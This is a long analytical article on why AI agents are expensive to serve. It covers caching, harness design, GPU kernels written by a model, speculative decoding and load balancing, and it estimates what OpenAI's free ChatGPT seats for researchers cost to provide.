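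Much of the explanation is that tool results made up little of the cost. The runs were short, averaging about four and a half turns, so most of the context was Claude Code's own instructions and tool definitions. Weinberger and Hozez attributed 74.7% of the cost to these and only 3.3% to tool results. Cutting that 3.3% by 38.4% saves about 1.3% of the bill, and a little extra work easily cancels that saving.

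With RTK-ML, the agent took 4.69 turns on average instead of 4.46, and a closer look at some runs showed that it started editing later and repeated more searches. Perhaps the condensed results had left out something the model needed. Extra turns matter on longer tasks too. In the 30-request example, suppose an add-on cuts what each step adds from 3,000 tokens to 2,400. At July prices with caching, this saves 15% of the input cost, but the saving disappears if the agent then needs 34 requests.

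Condensed results can also cause errors. In an earlier trial, the agent sent its search results to a command that counts matches per file. The command received RTK-ML's condensed list instead of the raw lines, so the counts were wrong. Weinberger and Hozez fixed this before the main experiment.

It's less clear that missing text caused the higher bill. On the smallest model, 87 of 100 tasks had less than 0.1% of their tool results removed, so nearly all the compression came from the other 13. RTK-ML also reordered results and added hints about which files to open, and either could have changed the agent's behaviour.

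Tool results' small share of the cost doesn't carry over to long tasks either. In the 30-request example, they account for 96 cents of the $2.02, so shortening them could save much more. Weinberger and Hozez ran some longer sessions, in which an earlier PointFive build cost 6.5% more than plain Claude Code, but these covered only three tasks.

The cost breakdown is more encouraging for OpenAI than the headline result. Three quarters of the cost came from the harness's own instructions and tool definitions, which OpenAI can change but an outside add-on cannot. Deferred discovery removes part of that text. OpenAI's 10,000-token cap on tool results is closer to what RTK-ML did and carries more of the same risk.

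Results can also reverse from one agent to another. When Weinberger and Hozez tried Headroom on OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Luna, the estimated cost of 40 tasks was 12.5% lower than without it, but the tasks took more than three times as long. The reason for the saving is unclear, because Headroom recorded no compression.

Other researchers have saved money by cutting tokens. *TokenEconomizer* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that follows an agent through a series of tasks in the same project and aims to reduce the costs that recur. It cut the average token cost of Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot's agent by 18.4% to 30.9%, with comparable success. *FlowPlan* (2026) compares several methods and concludes that avoiding repeated interactions saves more than shortening the context when the shortening takes a lot of computation, which is a point in favour of Code Mode.

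It also suggests caution about compaction, as does some evidence from everyday use. Daniel Vaughan's blog post on the PointFive experiment cites a study by Liu and colleagues of 13.5 million GitHub Copilot sessions. Compaction occurred in 7.8% of sessions, took up 22% of turn time and eliminated 66.1% of cache hits. The share of cached text also fell with pauses, from above 95% after less than two minutes of inactivity to at most 5% after more than ten.

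### Comparisons of whole harnesses

Add-ons change only part of what goes into a request. In *The Harness Effect*, Sayed Ali, Novik and colleagues (2026) replaced the entire harness and kept the models and tasks the same. Six models from five companies each did 22 office tasks, such as answering questions about a contract, once with an older agent loop and once with a new harness. The older loop repeated a 49-kilobyte prompt at every turn and cut text out of the middle when the context overflowed. The new harness resembles OpenAI's in that it keeps the start of the prompt stable, loads detailed instructions only when a task needs them, summarises old history and moves long tool results into files.

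Average cost per task fell by 41%, from 21 cents to 12, and tokens per task fell by 38%, from 14,200 to 8,800. The median time per task fell from 48 seconds to 27. Every model became at least a third cheaper to use. A panel of language models scored how well the tasks were done, and the average rose from 0.78 to 0.81, which the researchers treated as no real change.

All of them work for Writer, the company that makes both harnesses and one of the six models. They disclosed this and listed several weaknesses in their study. They ran the older loop only once, so they don't know how much its costs vary from run to run. They also counted every input token at the full list price, so the 41% leaves out the discount for cached input, even though they call caching the most important factor in cost that a harness controls. For a customer who already gets that discount, the saving in dollars would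 probably be smaller.

Some of the averages are hard to reconcile. A 49-kilobyte prompt is roughly 12,000 tokens, so a task totalling 14,200 tokens has room for little more than one turn, yet the researchers describe loops of many turns. The cost of 21 cents for 14,200 tokens is about $15 per million, three times Sol's July price for input, even though the six models include cheap ones and most of an agent's tokens are input. The direction of the result is plausible, but the exact percentages deserve little weight until someone outside Writer can check the records.

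One of the 22 tasks, a multi-step research synthesis, is close to the work researchers would do with free access. It was the most expensive task in the set. Its cost fell from 61 cents to 33, but its quality score also fell, from 0.80 to 0.60. The smaller models were the main cause.

In *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, the Belgian research centre imec measured the cost of hardware instead of tokens. It ran 64 coding tasks with OpenAI's own harness, Codex, and with Claude Code and a third harness called Pi, using two open models on GPUs priced at hourly rental rates. With the model GLM-5.3-Flash, Codex solved 33 tasks and the others solved 32 each. But Codex sent the model 192 million input tokens, against 480 million for Claude Code, and finished in about half the time. The GPUs cost $22.80 with Codex and $45 with either of the others, or 69 cents per solved task against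 $1.41.

With the smaller model Qwen3.8-27B, Claude Code used 35% more input than Codex, but its GPU bill was only about 10% higher, and it solved two more tasks. A good harness can apparently halve the hardware cost with one model and barely change it with another. imec did not run GPT-5.6 or compare Codex with earlier versions of Codex, so the test doesn't show how much OpenAI saved by improving it.

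## Making each token cheaper to compute

After the harness has trimmed a request and the cache has handled the repeated part, the remaining cost depends on how efficiently OpenAI uses its GPUs. Its engineers described half a dozen improvements, some in the July post and some in conversation with ByteByteGo, but gave figures for only two. Faster GPU code cut serving costs by 20%, and a better method of guessing upcoming tokens made token generation over 15% more efficient.

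### Reading the prompt and writing the reply

A request goes through two phases. In prefill, the GPU processes all the new input and stores its keys and values in the KV cache. In decode, the GPU generates the reply one token at a time.

All the input is available at the start of prefill, so the GPU can fetch the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produced) from memory once and apply them to thousands of tokens together. The chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast prefill runs. In decode, each token depends on the one before, so the GPU must fetch the weights again for every token, along with the conversation's KV cache. It spends most of its time moving data and leaves much of its arithmetic capacity unused.

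To illustrate the effect on agents with invented numbers, suppose a server holds 100 gigabytes of weights and can read 5,000 gigabytes a second from memory. Reading the weights takes 20 milliseconds, so a single conversation gets at most 50 tokens a second. With batching, the server works on ten replies at once, and each pass over the weights produces ten tokens instead of one. But on each pass the server must also read a separate KV cache for each conversation. At 0.3 megabytes per token, ten chats of 1,000 tokens add only 3 gigabytes to each pass. Ten agents at the end of the 30-request task, with 107,000 tokens each, add 321 gigabytes. A pass takes 84 milliseconds for the agents and 21 for the chats, so each output token takes about four times as much server time for the agents.

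The servers skip prefill for cached input, but they still read its keys and values every time they write a token, which is one reason it can't be entirely free. Slow decoding also helps explain why Sol's output costs six times as much per token as its input.

Because the two phases strain the hardware differently, OpenAI runs them on separate machines, each configured for its own bottleneck. When prefill finishes, OpenAI sends the KV cache over the network to a decode machine, which generates the reply. The separation also keeps one user's very long prompt from delaying other users' replies. However, OpenAI must transfer up to 32 gigabytes for the last request in the invented example. ByteByteGo gives no figure for the net saving.

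### Choosing a machine and keeping the cache

OpenAI also has to decide which machine gets each request. Choosing the least busy one can waste computation, because the KV cache for a conversation is on the machine that handled it last. At the thirtieth request of the example task, the machine with the cache has to process only the 3,000 new tokens, while any other would have to process all 107,000, about 36 times as many.

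If a machine can prefill 20,000 tokens a second, the new tokens take 0.15 seconds and the whole context takes more than five. It's worth waiting up to about five seconds in a queue for the machine with the cache. If the queue is longer, an idle machine would answer sooner, and redoing the work there would cost little if the machine had nothing else to do. OpenAI's router takes both the cache and the queue into account for every request.

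OpenAI balances its load at several levels. It first chooses a location and a type of chip based on geography and available capacity. The type of chip also depends on the model, according to Engineering Leadership. OpenAI's *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, from August, says the company steers demand among its many hardware suppliers towards the best performance per dollar. Within a cluster, the router considers each machine's load, the length of the context and the location of the cache. OpenAI then has to spread the work evenly across the chips that jointly run one copy of the model. Large models often send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, so if too many tokens need the same sub-network, one chip works while the others wait.

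OpenAI's engineers wrote that improvements in load balancing alone "dramatically reduced the cost" of serving its models, but did not say by how much. The saving could be large. For example, if uneven traffic keeps a fleet at 60% of its capacity and better routing raises that to 75%, the same traffic needs 20% fewer machines, which would match the saving from the rewritten GPU code.

The router can only send a conversation back to its cache if the servers still have it. Each cache grows with the length of its conversation. In the invented example, the caches for three or four long agent runs take up as much memory as the model's weights. A fleet holds many conversations, so its servers eventually have to discard some cached data.

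Discarding whatever has gone unused the longest can be a poor rule, because an agent waiting fifteen minutes for a test to finish will need its cache again, while someone who asked a chatbot for a recipe two minutes ago may never come back. If a discarded cache is needed again, the servers have to repeat the prefill, which is expensive. OpenAI looks at records of real traffic to learn which conversations tend to resume, and tests different rules against those records. It can also move a cache to slower, cheaper memory and bring it back later.

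### Rewriting the GPU code

The 20% figure comes from work on kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's mathematical operations on the GPU. A kernel might multiply two tables of numbers or add a correction to every number in a table. The GPU runs a long sequence of kernels to generate one token.

Kernels that do the same arithmetic can run at very different speeds. For example, if one kernel multiplies a large table by a constant and a second adds a correction, the GPU reads the table from memory twice and writes it back twice. A single kernel that does both steps reads and writes the table once, which halves the data the GPU has to move.

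OpenAI's engineers used GPT-5.6 Sol to look for savings like this. They wrote that the model found work the GPUs could do in advance, skip or do in parallel, and that it rewrote OpenAI's production kernels. OpenAI had trained it to write kernels in Triton and Gluon, two open-source programming languages that the company maintains. The model's changes, including broader kernel improvements, reduced "end-to-end serving costs by 20%".

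A 20% cut in end-to-end serving costs is a bigger achievement than a 20% gain in kernel speed, because serving costs also include ordinary processors, networking and idle time. If GPU computation accounted for 80% of the total, it would have to become 25% cheaper to bring the total down by 20%. It isn't clear which models benefited. In the July post, OpenAI referred to serving costs in general, but in the price announcement a day later it applied the 20% to Sol and said only that the kernel work had helped.

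Kernels written by a model could also be fast but wrong, and they are hard to check because computers round numbers with decimal places. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Even a correct kernel will therefore give slightly different results if it adds numbers in a new order, so a small error in the code can look like rounding.

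OpenAI's engineers named one tool they use for this problem, the open-source Floating-Point Sanitizer (FpSan). One of its developers explains in cp4space's *Schanuel's conjecture and the semantics of FPSan* that the tool is meant to make it easier to verify that two programs are algebraically equivalent. FpSan replaces rounded arithmetic with exact operations on whole numbers that keep selected rules of algebra. Two kernels that differ only in the order of their additions then give identical results. If one kernel reads the wrong number or fails to wait for another part of the chip, the results will usually differ.

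FpSan does not check rounding. In algebra, (a + b) − a equals b, but if a is very large and b is very small, a chip may return zero. According to Triton's *Floating-Point Sanitizer (FpSan)*, the tool is most useful when preserving the intended computation matters more than the exact numerical result. A kernel that passes could therefore still lose precision, and OpenAI would need ordinary numerical tests to detect that. The company hasn't said how many of Sol's kernels failed their checks.

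### Guessing several tokens ahead

In speculative decoding, a small, fast draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass. This works because a model can check several tokens in parallel, as in prefill, even though it has to write them one by one. Many tokens are easy to guess. For example, when the biologist's agent repeats a column name from the script, a much smaller model can usually complete it.

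Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, introduced the method and showed that it need not change the large model's output. Suppose the draft model gives "salinity" a 90% chance of being the next word and "temperature" 10%, while the large model would give them 60% and 40%. The draft model proposes "salinity" too often, so the system keeps that proposal only two thirds of the time (0.6 ÷ 0.9) and otherwise switches to "temperature". The final output matches the large model's probabilities exactly, with "salinity" appearing 60% of the time and "temperature" 40% (10% from the draft model's own proposals and 30% from the switches).

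The saving depends on how often the large model accepts a proposal. Call that probability a, and let the draft model propose k tokens per pass. The system always gets at least one token from a pass, because the large model supplies its own when it rejects a proposal, or adds one at the end if it accepts them all. It gets a second token if the first proposal passes (probability a), a third if the first two pass (a²), and so on. The expected number of tokens per pass is

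1 + a + a² + ... + a^k = (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

With a = 0.8 and k = 4, this comes to about 3.4 tokens per pass, so a 100-token reply takes about 30 passes through the large model instead of 100. The formula assumes that every proposal has the same chance of acceptance, regardless of the others. This is a simplification, because some stretches of real text are harder to predict than others.

The large model also wastes some computation, because it checks all four proposals even when it rejects the first and discards the other three. The table shows the trade-off, excluding the draft model's computation.

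| Acceptance rate | Tokens proposed | Tokens per pass | Arithmetic per token, compared with ordinary decoding |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 4 | 2.3 | 2.2 times |
| 80% | 4 | 3.4 | 1.5 times |
| 80% | 10 | 4.6 | 2.4 times |
| 87% | 4 | 3.9 | 1.3 times |

Speculative decoding reduces the number of times the GPU has to read the weights and the KV cache, and that reading is usually the bottleneck in decode. It increases the amount of arithmetic, contrary to Engineering Leadership's claim that it heavily reduces the overall computation. The extra arithmetic adds almost no time as long as the chip has spare capacity. A server that already handles a large batch of conversations may not have any, and then the method saves less.

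Leviathan and colleagues at Google tested the method on T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters. The model ran two to three times as fast as it did in a standard implementation, with identical outputs. The reduction in cost per token could be smaller than this gain in speed, for the reason just given.

OpenAI's figure of more than 15% is for an improved draft model, so it comes on top of whatever speculative decoding was already saving. GPT-5.6 Sol ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's size, structure and features. A modest improvement could be enough, since with four proposals per pass, raising the acceptance rate from 80% to 87% would produce 15% more tokens per pass. A smaller draft model with the same acceptance rate would also help, because it would make its proposals faster.

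OpenAI doesn't define "token-generation efficiency". ByteByteGo reports that the main measure of a draft model is how many proposed tokens the large model accepts per pass. If the 15% refers to that, the cost saving is probably a little lower, because part of the cost of each pass doesn't depend on how many tokens are accepted.

### Settings for different kinds of traffic

The best configuration for a server depends on what people use it for. A chatbot that writes essays takes short prompts and produces long replies, while a coding agent's model takes a long, mostly cached prompt and produces a short tool call. Larger batches let the server handle more requests each time it reads the weights, but each user waits longer for the next token and the KV caches take up more memory. OpenAI also has to decide how to divide a model among chips and how much memory to reserve for caches.

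These choices affect one another, and five settings with ten possible values each give 100,000 configurations for every kind of traffic. OpenAI's engineers used to rely on rules of thumb. With Sol, they now analyse real workloads, generate candidate configurations and test them for each case. They told ByteByteGo that tests need to imitate real traffic closely, because a change that looks good offline can make things worse in production.

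They also said they regretted it every time they concentrated on one favourite technique, because the large gains had come from combining many small ones. This makes it harder to work out how much each technique contributes. For example, better routing raises the share of requests that hit the cache, which leaves less prefill for a faster kernel to speed up.

### How much of this the model did itself

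According to OpenAI's engineers, Sol rewrote production kernels "autonomously" and also ran the draft-model project on its own, from experiments through training, intervening when hardware failed or training became unstable. For routing and server settings, they described it more as a tool that helps them analyse traffic and test ideas.

In August, OpenAI published further evidence that models can write very good kernels, in the first results for its own inference chip, Jalapeño. A later model, working in Codex, wrote code for parts of the open-weight GPT-OSS models, and this code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as existing code by human experts. Those figures cover only selected parts of the models. If these parts took up half of the running time, the whole model would need 17% to 22% less time, so a 20% saving from kernel work is plausible.

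However, OpenAI's agents often fail at this kind of work. In November, OpenAI estimated that they succeeded without human help at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks in writing inference and serving code, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The first number fits the account of Sol supervising the training of its draft model. The second fits the account of the kernels less well, but a low success rate matters less when checking the results costs little. If an agent writes a hundred versions of a kernel and automatic tests reject all but the fastest correct one, the other 99 do no harm beyond the cost of producing them.

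OpenAI has been more open about failures in the related work of repairing ChatGPT slowdowns. In November, Okay Zed and Cyrus Forbes of OpenAI described a system for this in *How OpenAI's Performance Factory keeps ChatGPT fast*. When an alert reports a slowdown, a Codex agent looks for the cause and a second session tries to disprove the diagnosis. If it can't, an agent writes a fix for an engineer to review. After the fix goes live, another agent checks whether the service has recovered.

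In just over three months, the system tracked more than 1,700 investigations and identified a cause in over 600. Rupture Brief Tech's *OpenAI Says Its Codex Agents Found the Cause of More Than 600* (2026) reports these OpenAI figures alongside numbers VentureBeat obtained on what happened next. About 400 cases reached a proposed fix. About 50 of the fixes that OpenAI eventually shipped drew on or matched an agent's suggestion, and about 15, less than 4% of the proposals, were exactly what Codex had written.

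The diagnoses were better than the repairs. OpenAI checked 100 diagnoses by hand and graded 70% as accurate, although it didn't explain how it chose the 100. The second session sends back about a quarter of diagnoses. *OpenAI Built a 'Performance Factory' Where Codex Agents Fix ChatGPT Slowdowns* (Faisal, 2026) reported that some proposed fixes were more complicated than necessary and others caused new problems. The 4% probably understates the agents' ability, because engineers didn't have time to keep up with the investigations, and no one has published what happened to the other proposals.

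Fixing a slowdown is also messier than speeding up a kernel. *Keeping ChatGPT Fast in the Agentic Era*, the abstract of an OpenAI keynote at QCon AI Boston, lists more than a dozen things that can affect a single request, including networking, authentication and loading the conversation. A fix may also require a judgement, such as whether faster replies are worth the risk of showing outdated data, whereas a new kernel only has to compute the same thing in less time. So the Performance Factory doesn't contradict what OpenAI said about Sol's kernels, but it is a reason to ask how many attempts engineers discarded or edited before the 20% saving appeared.

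The Performance Factory mostly restores a service's earlier speed after something goes wrong, and OpenAI has not published any resulting improvement in speed or cost. It therefore shouldn't count as a further cost reduction either.

### What the two figures add up to

OpenAI has not said how much cheaper all these changes together made its models to run. The two figures it did publish allow a rough estimate. A 20% cut leaves 80% of the original cost. Producing 15% more tokens with the same hardware divides the cost of each by 1.15, a saving of 13%. Together they give

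0.80 / 1.15 ≈ 0.70

or a cut of about 30%, so a free seat that cost OpenAI $100 a month to serve would cost $70.

This calculation assumes that the two gains are independent and that both apply to all of the serving cost, but both assumptions are doubtful. A better draft model speeds up decode but not prefill. If decode accounted for half of the cost, the combined saving would be 25%. In the 30-request task with perfect caching, output makes up 22% of the bill at July's list prices. If decode's share of the cost were the same, the combined saving would be only 22%. Decode's true share is probably higher, since part of the charge for cached input presumably covers the memory that decode has to read, but OpenAI doesn't publish that share.

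The gains may also overlap. If OpenAI introduced the new draft model during the period in which it measured the 20%, that figure could already include some of the 15%. If it includes all of the 15%, the combined gain would be no more than 20%.

However, the estimate leaves out load balancing, cache management and the tuned settings, so the total could well exceed 30%. OpenAI described load balancing in stronger terms than anything else. It hasn't published the starting point for either percentage or the dates when the changes reached its servers, so outsiders can't tell how much cheaper a token was in July than in, say, April.

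### The report of a halved cost in June

In June, a month before the engineers' post, The Information published a larger figure in Stephanie Palazzolo's *OpenAI Discovers New Way to Cut Inference Costs in Half*. According to one person with knowledge of the discussions, OpenAI engineers had told colleagues that month that new optimizations could more than halve the cost of running existing models. OpenAI had tried the optimizations on the version of ChatGPT for visitors without an account, and at one point needed only a couple of hundred GPUs to serve those visitors.

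That number is hard to interpret. OpenAI limits how much these visitors can use ChatGPT, so they may never have needed many GPUs. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly cut response costs for guest ChatGPT users* notes that no one outside the company knows how many GPUs it used for guests before, or whether the savings would carry over to the full product. A guest's short chat is a very different workload from an agent with 100,000 tokens of context.

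Palazzolo did not know what the engineers had done and listed some possibilities. Three of them, reusing keys and values, batching, and sending queries to less demanding parts of a model, resemble things OpenAI described in its July post. Another, quantization, which means storing a model's numbers less precisely, is absent from that post. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the size of the weights, which could nearly halve the cost of decode for short conversations, though quantization can slightly change the model's output.

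The June and July reports could describe the same, overlapping or different work. If the July savings of about 30% were part of the halving reported in June, the other changes would have to cut the remaining cost by a further 28%. Load balancing might plausibly account for that. If the two were separate and applied to the same traffic, the cost would fall by about 65%, but no source supports that combination. OpenAI published the kernel and draft-model gains under its engineers' names, so they are better documented than the halving, which comes from one anonymous account and covers one small part of ChatGPT.

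## What a $200-a-month seat is worth and what it costs to provide

A 30% cut in serving cost saves OpenAI $3 a month on a seat that costs $10 to serve and $300 on one that costs $1,000. Whether the savings could pay for the free programme therefore depends on what a seat costs to serve, which we can't work out from the $200 monthly price of ChatGPT Pro.

### Three amounts for the same seat

The list value of a seat is what OpenAI charges for a comparable plan, which is $200 a month, or $2,400 a year. For a year of access, the first 10,000 seats come to $24 million and all 100,000 come to $240 million. About 20,000 researchers from 33 countries had joined by mid-November, according to *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. At list price, a year of Pro for that many people would cost $48 million.

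A seat can be worth much less than its list price to the person who gets it. A physicist who was already paying for Pro saves $2,400 a year. One who was paying $20 a month for Plus saves $240 a year and gets a bigger plan. For one who would have paid at most $50 a month, the seat is worth $600 a year. Probably few academics were paying $200 a month, so $240 million is likely to overstate the programme's monetary value to its members.

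The cost of serving a seat depends almost entirely on how much it is used. A seat that nobody logs into still has a list value of $2,400 but costs almost nothing to serve.

The opportunity cost of a free seat is what OpenAI gives up by using its GPUs for this researcher. If a free task takes ten minutes of server time that a paying customer would have used, OpenAI loses what that customer would have paid. If the server would otherwise have been idle, OpenAI gives up nothing and pays only for a little electricity. OpenAI says demand is outgrowing its capacity, so free tasks may often take GPU time that had another use.

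### The $250 million commitment

After the $50 million for NextGenAI, about $200 million of OpenAI's research commitment remains. That has to cover the free seats and the work with the Department of Energy, whose Genesis Mission, according to OpenAI, is meant to bring frontier AI to national laboratories and universities.

At first sight the seats don't fit. Their list value of $240 million and NextGenAI's $50 million already add up to $290 million, before any money for the Genesis Mission. This could mean that OpenAI counts the seats at less than list price. But "more than $250 million" has no upper limit, and the timing matters too. Many researchers would join during 2027 and use part of their year after the commitment ends. If 10,000 started in August 2026 and the other 90,000 joined in equal groups at the start of each month of 2027, the later group would have an average of 6.5 months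 each before the end of the year. The list value of all the access up to that point would be

10,000 × 12 × $200 + 90,000 × 6.5 × $200 = $24 million + $117 million = $141 million

which leaves $59 million for the Genesis Mission. The commitment is therefore compatible with seats at full list price. It is just as compatible with seats at a serving cost of $40 a month, which would come to $28 million over the same period, with far more left over for other things.

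So the comparison can't show how much OpenAI expects to spend on a seat, or how much of the commitment is money it would otherwise have kept. Counting seats at cost rather than list price could change the total by more than $100 million.

### Why the cost of a flat-fee plan depends on who uses it

A Pro subscriber pays $200 a month whether they send three messages or run agents all day. Suppose 100 subscribers pay $20,000 a month between them. Thirty hardly use their accounts and cost a negligible amount to serve, sixty cost OpenAI $60 each, and ten cost $1,500 each. The total cost is $18,600, so OpenAI makes an average profit of $14 per subscriber, even though it loses $1,300 on each of the ten heavy users. If two of the sixty become heavy users, the cost rises to $21,480 and OpenAI loses $1,480 a month on the group.

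In January 2025, a month after Pro launched, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company was losing money on Pro subscriptions because people used them much more than it had expected. This is weak evidence about Pro in 2026, because OpenAI has since replaced the models, cut the cost of running them and added agents.

Outsiders can't look up the current margin. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) had to piece together plausible revenues and costs for an earlier model, GPT-5, from press reports, leaks and Altman's remarks. They write that Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both seem to think AI models are profitable, even though they don't appear to be. A company can earn more from a model than it costs to run and still lose money overall, because it is also paying to train the next one. Even with a reliable average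 margin for all of OpenAI, we wouldn't know the margin on Pro, whose subscribers presumably use more than most.

Individual users can compare their subscription fee with what the same work would have cost at per-token prices. Anand, in *AI coding agent subscription ROI*, got about $400 worth of use from a $20 ChatGPT Plus subscription, not counting ordinary chats, and about $35 from a $20 Claude subscription. OpenAI would break even on that ChatGPT use only if serving it cost a twentieth of the list price. If a $200 Pro account gave the same ratio of use to fee, it would provide up to $4,000 of use a month at list prices. These figures come from one enthusiastic user, though, and companies often change the limits on these plans.

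Without those limits, a single account could cost OpenAI almost any amount. Programme members get higher limits than usual, so the most that one of them can cost is also higher. Below the limit, the cost depends on the mix of people.

That mix probably differs from Pro's. People who pay $200 a month usually expect to use the account heavily, while those who get it free may just be curious. Under the original terms, up to four in five seats go to invited collaborators, who may be less eager than the person who applied. But applicants had to describe how they would use the models in their research, and free users have no monthly bill to prompt them to cancel or economise. On balance, the average free seat probably costs less to serve than the average Pro account, although nobody outside OpenAI can check.

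### What programme members have done so far

The best information on actual use comes from *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI paper on the programme's summer pilot. It analyses over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 members. 智东西 puts the total at more than 580,000, or about 320 per scientist, across ChatGPT's chat and Work modes and Codex.

The programme opened on 29 July and the paper is dated 6 November, so the messages span at most 100 days if they all come from the programme. That works out to at least 22 messages a week per scientist, or roughly 100 a month. Across everyone who uses ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics, OpenAI reports 8.4 million messages a week from 1.3 million people, or about 6.5 each. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) had already given those two numbers in January, so the July announcement was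 probably repeating older data. Programme members seem to use the service more than three times as much as other scientific users.

This may not hold for 100,000 people. In *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, an article in the newspaper China Science Daily, 许 (2026) reports the criticism that everyone in the sample was already interested in using AI. Researchers who join later could well be less interested.

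A more basic problem is that the cost of 320 messages depends heavily on how much work each one requires. If a chemist asks for a clearer version of a paragraph, with 2,000 tokens of context and a 500-token reply, the message costs 2.5 cents at Sol's July list prices. The marine biologist's request to find the mistake in a script was also a single message. If the agent needed 30 requests to handle it, as in the longer worked example, it would cost $2.02 even with perfect caching, or 81 times as much. So 100 messages a month could cost $2.50 if they are all like the chemist's and $202 if they are all like the biologist's.

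The product a message came from is a poor guide to its cost. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of how people use Codex, that 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns in one week in June involved at least one outside tool. A deep research question typed into ChatGPT can cost more than a small job in Codex. If the model reads 200 web pages of 2,500 tokens each to answer it, those pages alone add 500,000 input tokens, or $2.50 at July prices.

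Short messages can be expensive too, because the model has to process the whole history of a long agent task to answer even a one-line follow-up. Liao and colleagues found that scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests.

Johnston and colleagues also provide a rough measure of how much more an agent user consumes. Fewer than 1% of active users on personal plans had used Codex in the previous 28 days, yet Codex produced 16.5% of all the output tokens on those plans. Divide 16.5% of the tokens among 1% of the users, and the other 83.5% among everyone, and the average Codex user generated at least

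(16.5 / 1) / (83.5 / 100) ≈ 20

times as many tokens in Codex as the average user generated in ChatGPT. The gap in cost is probably even larger, since this counts only output and agents mostly consume input. OpenAI's bill for the free seats will therefore depend much more on how many members take up agents than on how many messages they send.

Scientists' use of their seats suggests that many haven't gone far in that direction. Reading and learning made up 28% of the average scientist's messages, and writing and communication made up another 27%. Some of that is surely agent work, such as a literature review in ChatGPT Work, but much of it could be ordinary chat.

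### Three researchers and their costs

We can use the $2.02 task to put rough numbers on different kinds of use. Suppose a light user runs five such tasks a month, a steady user runs two every working day, or 40 a month, and a heavy user runs 20 every working day, or 400 a month. The heavy user would need to run several agents at once. In Johnston and colleagues' data, 63.9% of Codex users on personal plans never did that during the week studied, so heavy users should be a minority.

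Serving costs in the table are estimated at half the list price. That ratio is an assumption with no published figure behind it, but the estimates are easy to rescale. The last column lowers them by about 30%, which is what OpenAI's two published efficiency gains might add up to.

| Researcher | Tasks a month | At July list prices | Serving cost | Serving cost after a 30% cut |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
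| Light | 5 | $10.10 | $5.05 | $3.54 |
| Steady | 40 | $80.80 | $40.40 | $28.28 |
| Heavy | 400 | $808.00 | $404.00 | $282.80 |

Ordinary chat would add a few dollars to each row, and imperfect caching would add more. One of OpenAI's coding customers got 87% of its input from the cache. At that rate, the task costs $2.83 instead of $2.02, and every dollar figure in the table rises by 40%.

Under these assumptions, OpenAI spends less than the $200 list value on the light and steady users even without the cost cut, and more than $200 on the heavy user even with it. Serving cost reaches $200 at about 198 tasks a month before the cut and 283 after it, so the cut brings the cost below $200 only for people who run about 10 to 14 tasks every working day.

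The cost of the whole programme depends on how heavily members use their seats. If 70% of 100,000 members are light users, 25% steady and 5% heavy, the average seat costs $34 a month to serve, and a year of seats costs about $41 million. The 30% cut brings that down to $28 million. The 5% who are heavy users account for 60% of the cost.

With 40% light, 40% steady and 20% heavy users, the yearly cost is $119 million before the cut and $83 million after it. The cut saves $36 million a year with this mix, compared with $12 million with the first. If serving cost were a quarter of list price instead of half, all these amounts would halve. If OpenAI made no margin on its list prices, they would double, and this mix would cost $238 million before the cut, just under the $240 million list value.

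The cost estimate is uncertain by more than OpenAI saved, because we don't know how many members would be heavy users. Starting from the cheaper mix, moving fewer than four in every hundred members from light to heavy use would be enough to cancel the 30% cut. OpenAI can prevent that with usage limits, and would probably need them to offer free agents to 100,000 people.

The programme has costs besides inference, because OpenAI also promised its members training and access to specialists who know research workflows. If each member used one hour of a specialist's time at $60 an hour, the total would be $6 million. For a light user, that hour would cost about as much as a year of serving.

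### What else the GPUs could have done

The estimates so far are based on the assumption that OpenAI can buy more GPU time whenever it needs to. When capacity is short, it has to turn away other work to provide the seat, and cheaper inference then helps less than one might expect.

If OpenAI's servers are full and each of the steady user's 40 free tasks displaces a paid task of the same kind, OpenAI loses the $80.80 that paying customers would have spent. It would spend $40.40 on serving either way, so the two amounts shouldn't be added. In this case, the seat has a monthly list value of $200, a serving cost of about $40 and an opportunity cost of about $81.

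If serving cost falls by 30%, the free tasks take less GPU time, but so do the paid tasks they displace. One free task still displaces one paid task, so the opportunity cost is still $80.80. It falls only if OpenAI lowers its prices, or if the efficiency gains create so much spare capacity that nobody has to wait. Servers that need 30% less time per task can handle 43% more tasks, but other work may fill that extra capacity straight away.

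OpenAI seems to put freed GPUs to other uses within days. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's September post about how its own researchers use agents, reports that new security rules restricted experiments with Astra in August. In the following week, GPU time for those experiments fell by 59.2%, while GPU time for experiments on other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These were training experiments, so they don't show how quickly paying customers would use spare capacity. But OpenAI could also use GPUs for research if they weren't serving free seats.

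The calculation assumes the worst case, in which every free task displaces a sale at full price. But demand varies over the day, and a researcher who starts a long job when it is low displaces very little. Some of the displaced work would have come from subscribers who pay a flat fee, so OpenAI would not immediately lose money if their replies took a little longer. For most seats, the opportunity cost is probably between zero and the list price of the tokens.

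OpenAI also loses subscription revenue from members who were already paying, and better kernels or caching would not reduce that loss. If 5% of the 100,000 members had been paying for Pro and 30% for Plus, and all of them stopped, OpenAI would lose $12 million a year from Pro and $7.2 million from Plus. These shares are guesses, though a group already keen on AI presumably included some subscribers.

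### How much people use when nobody limits them

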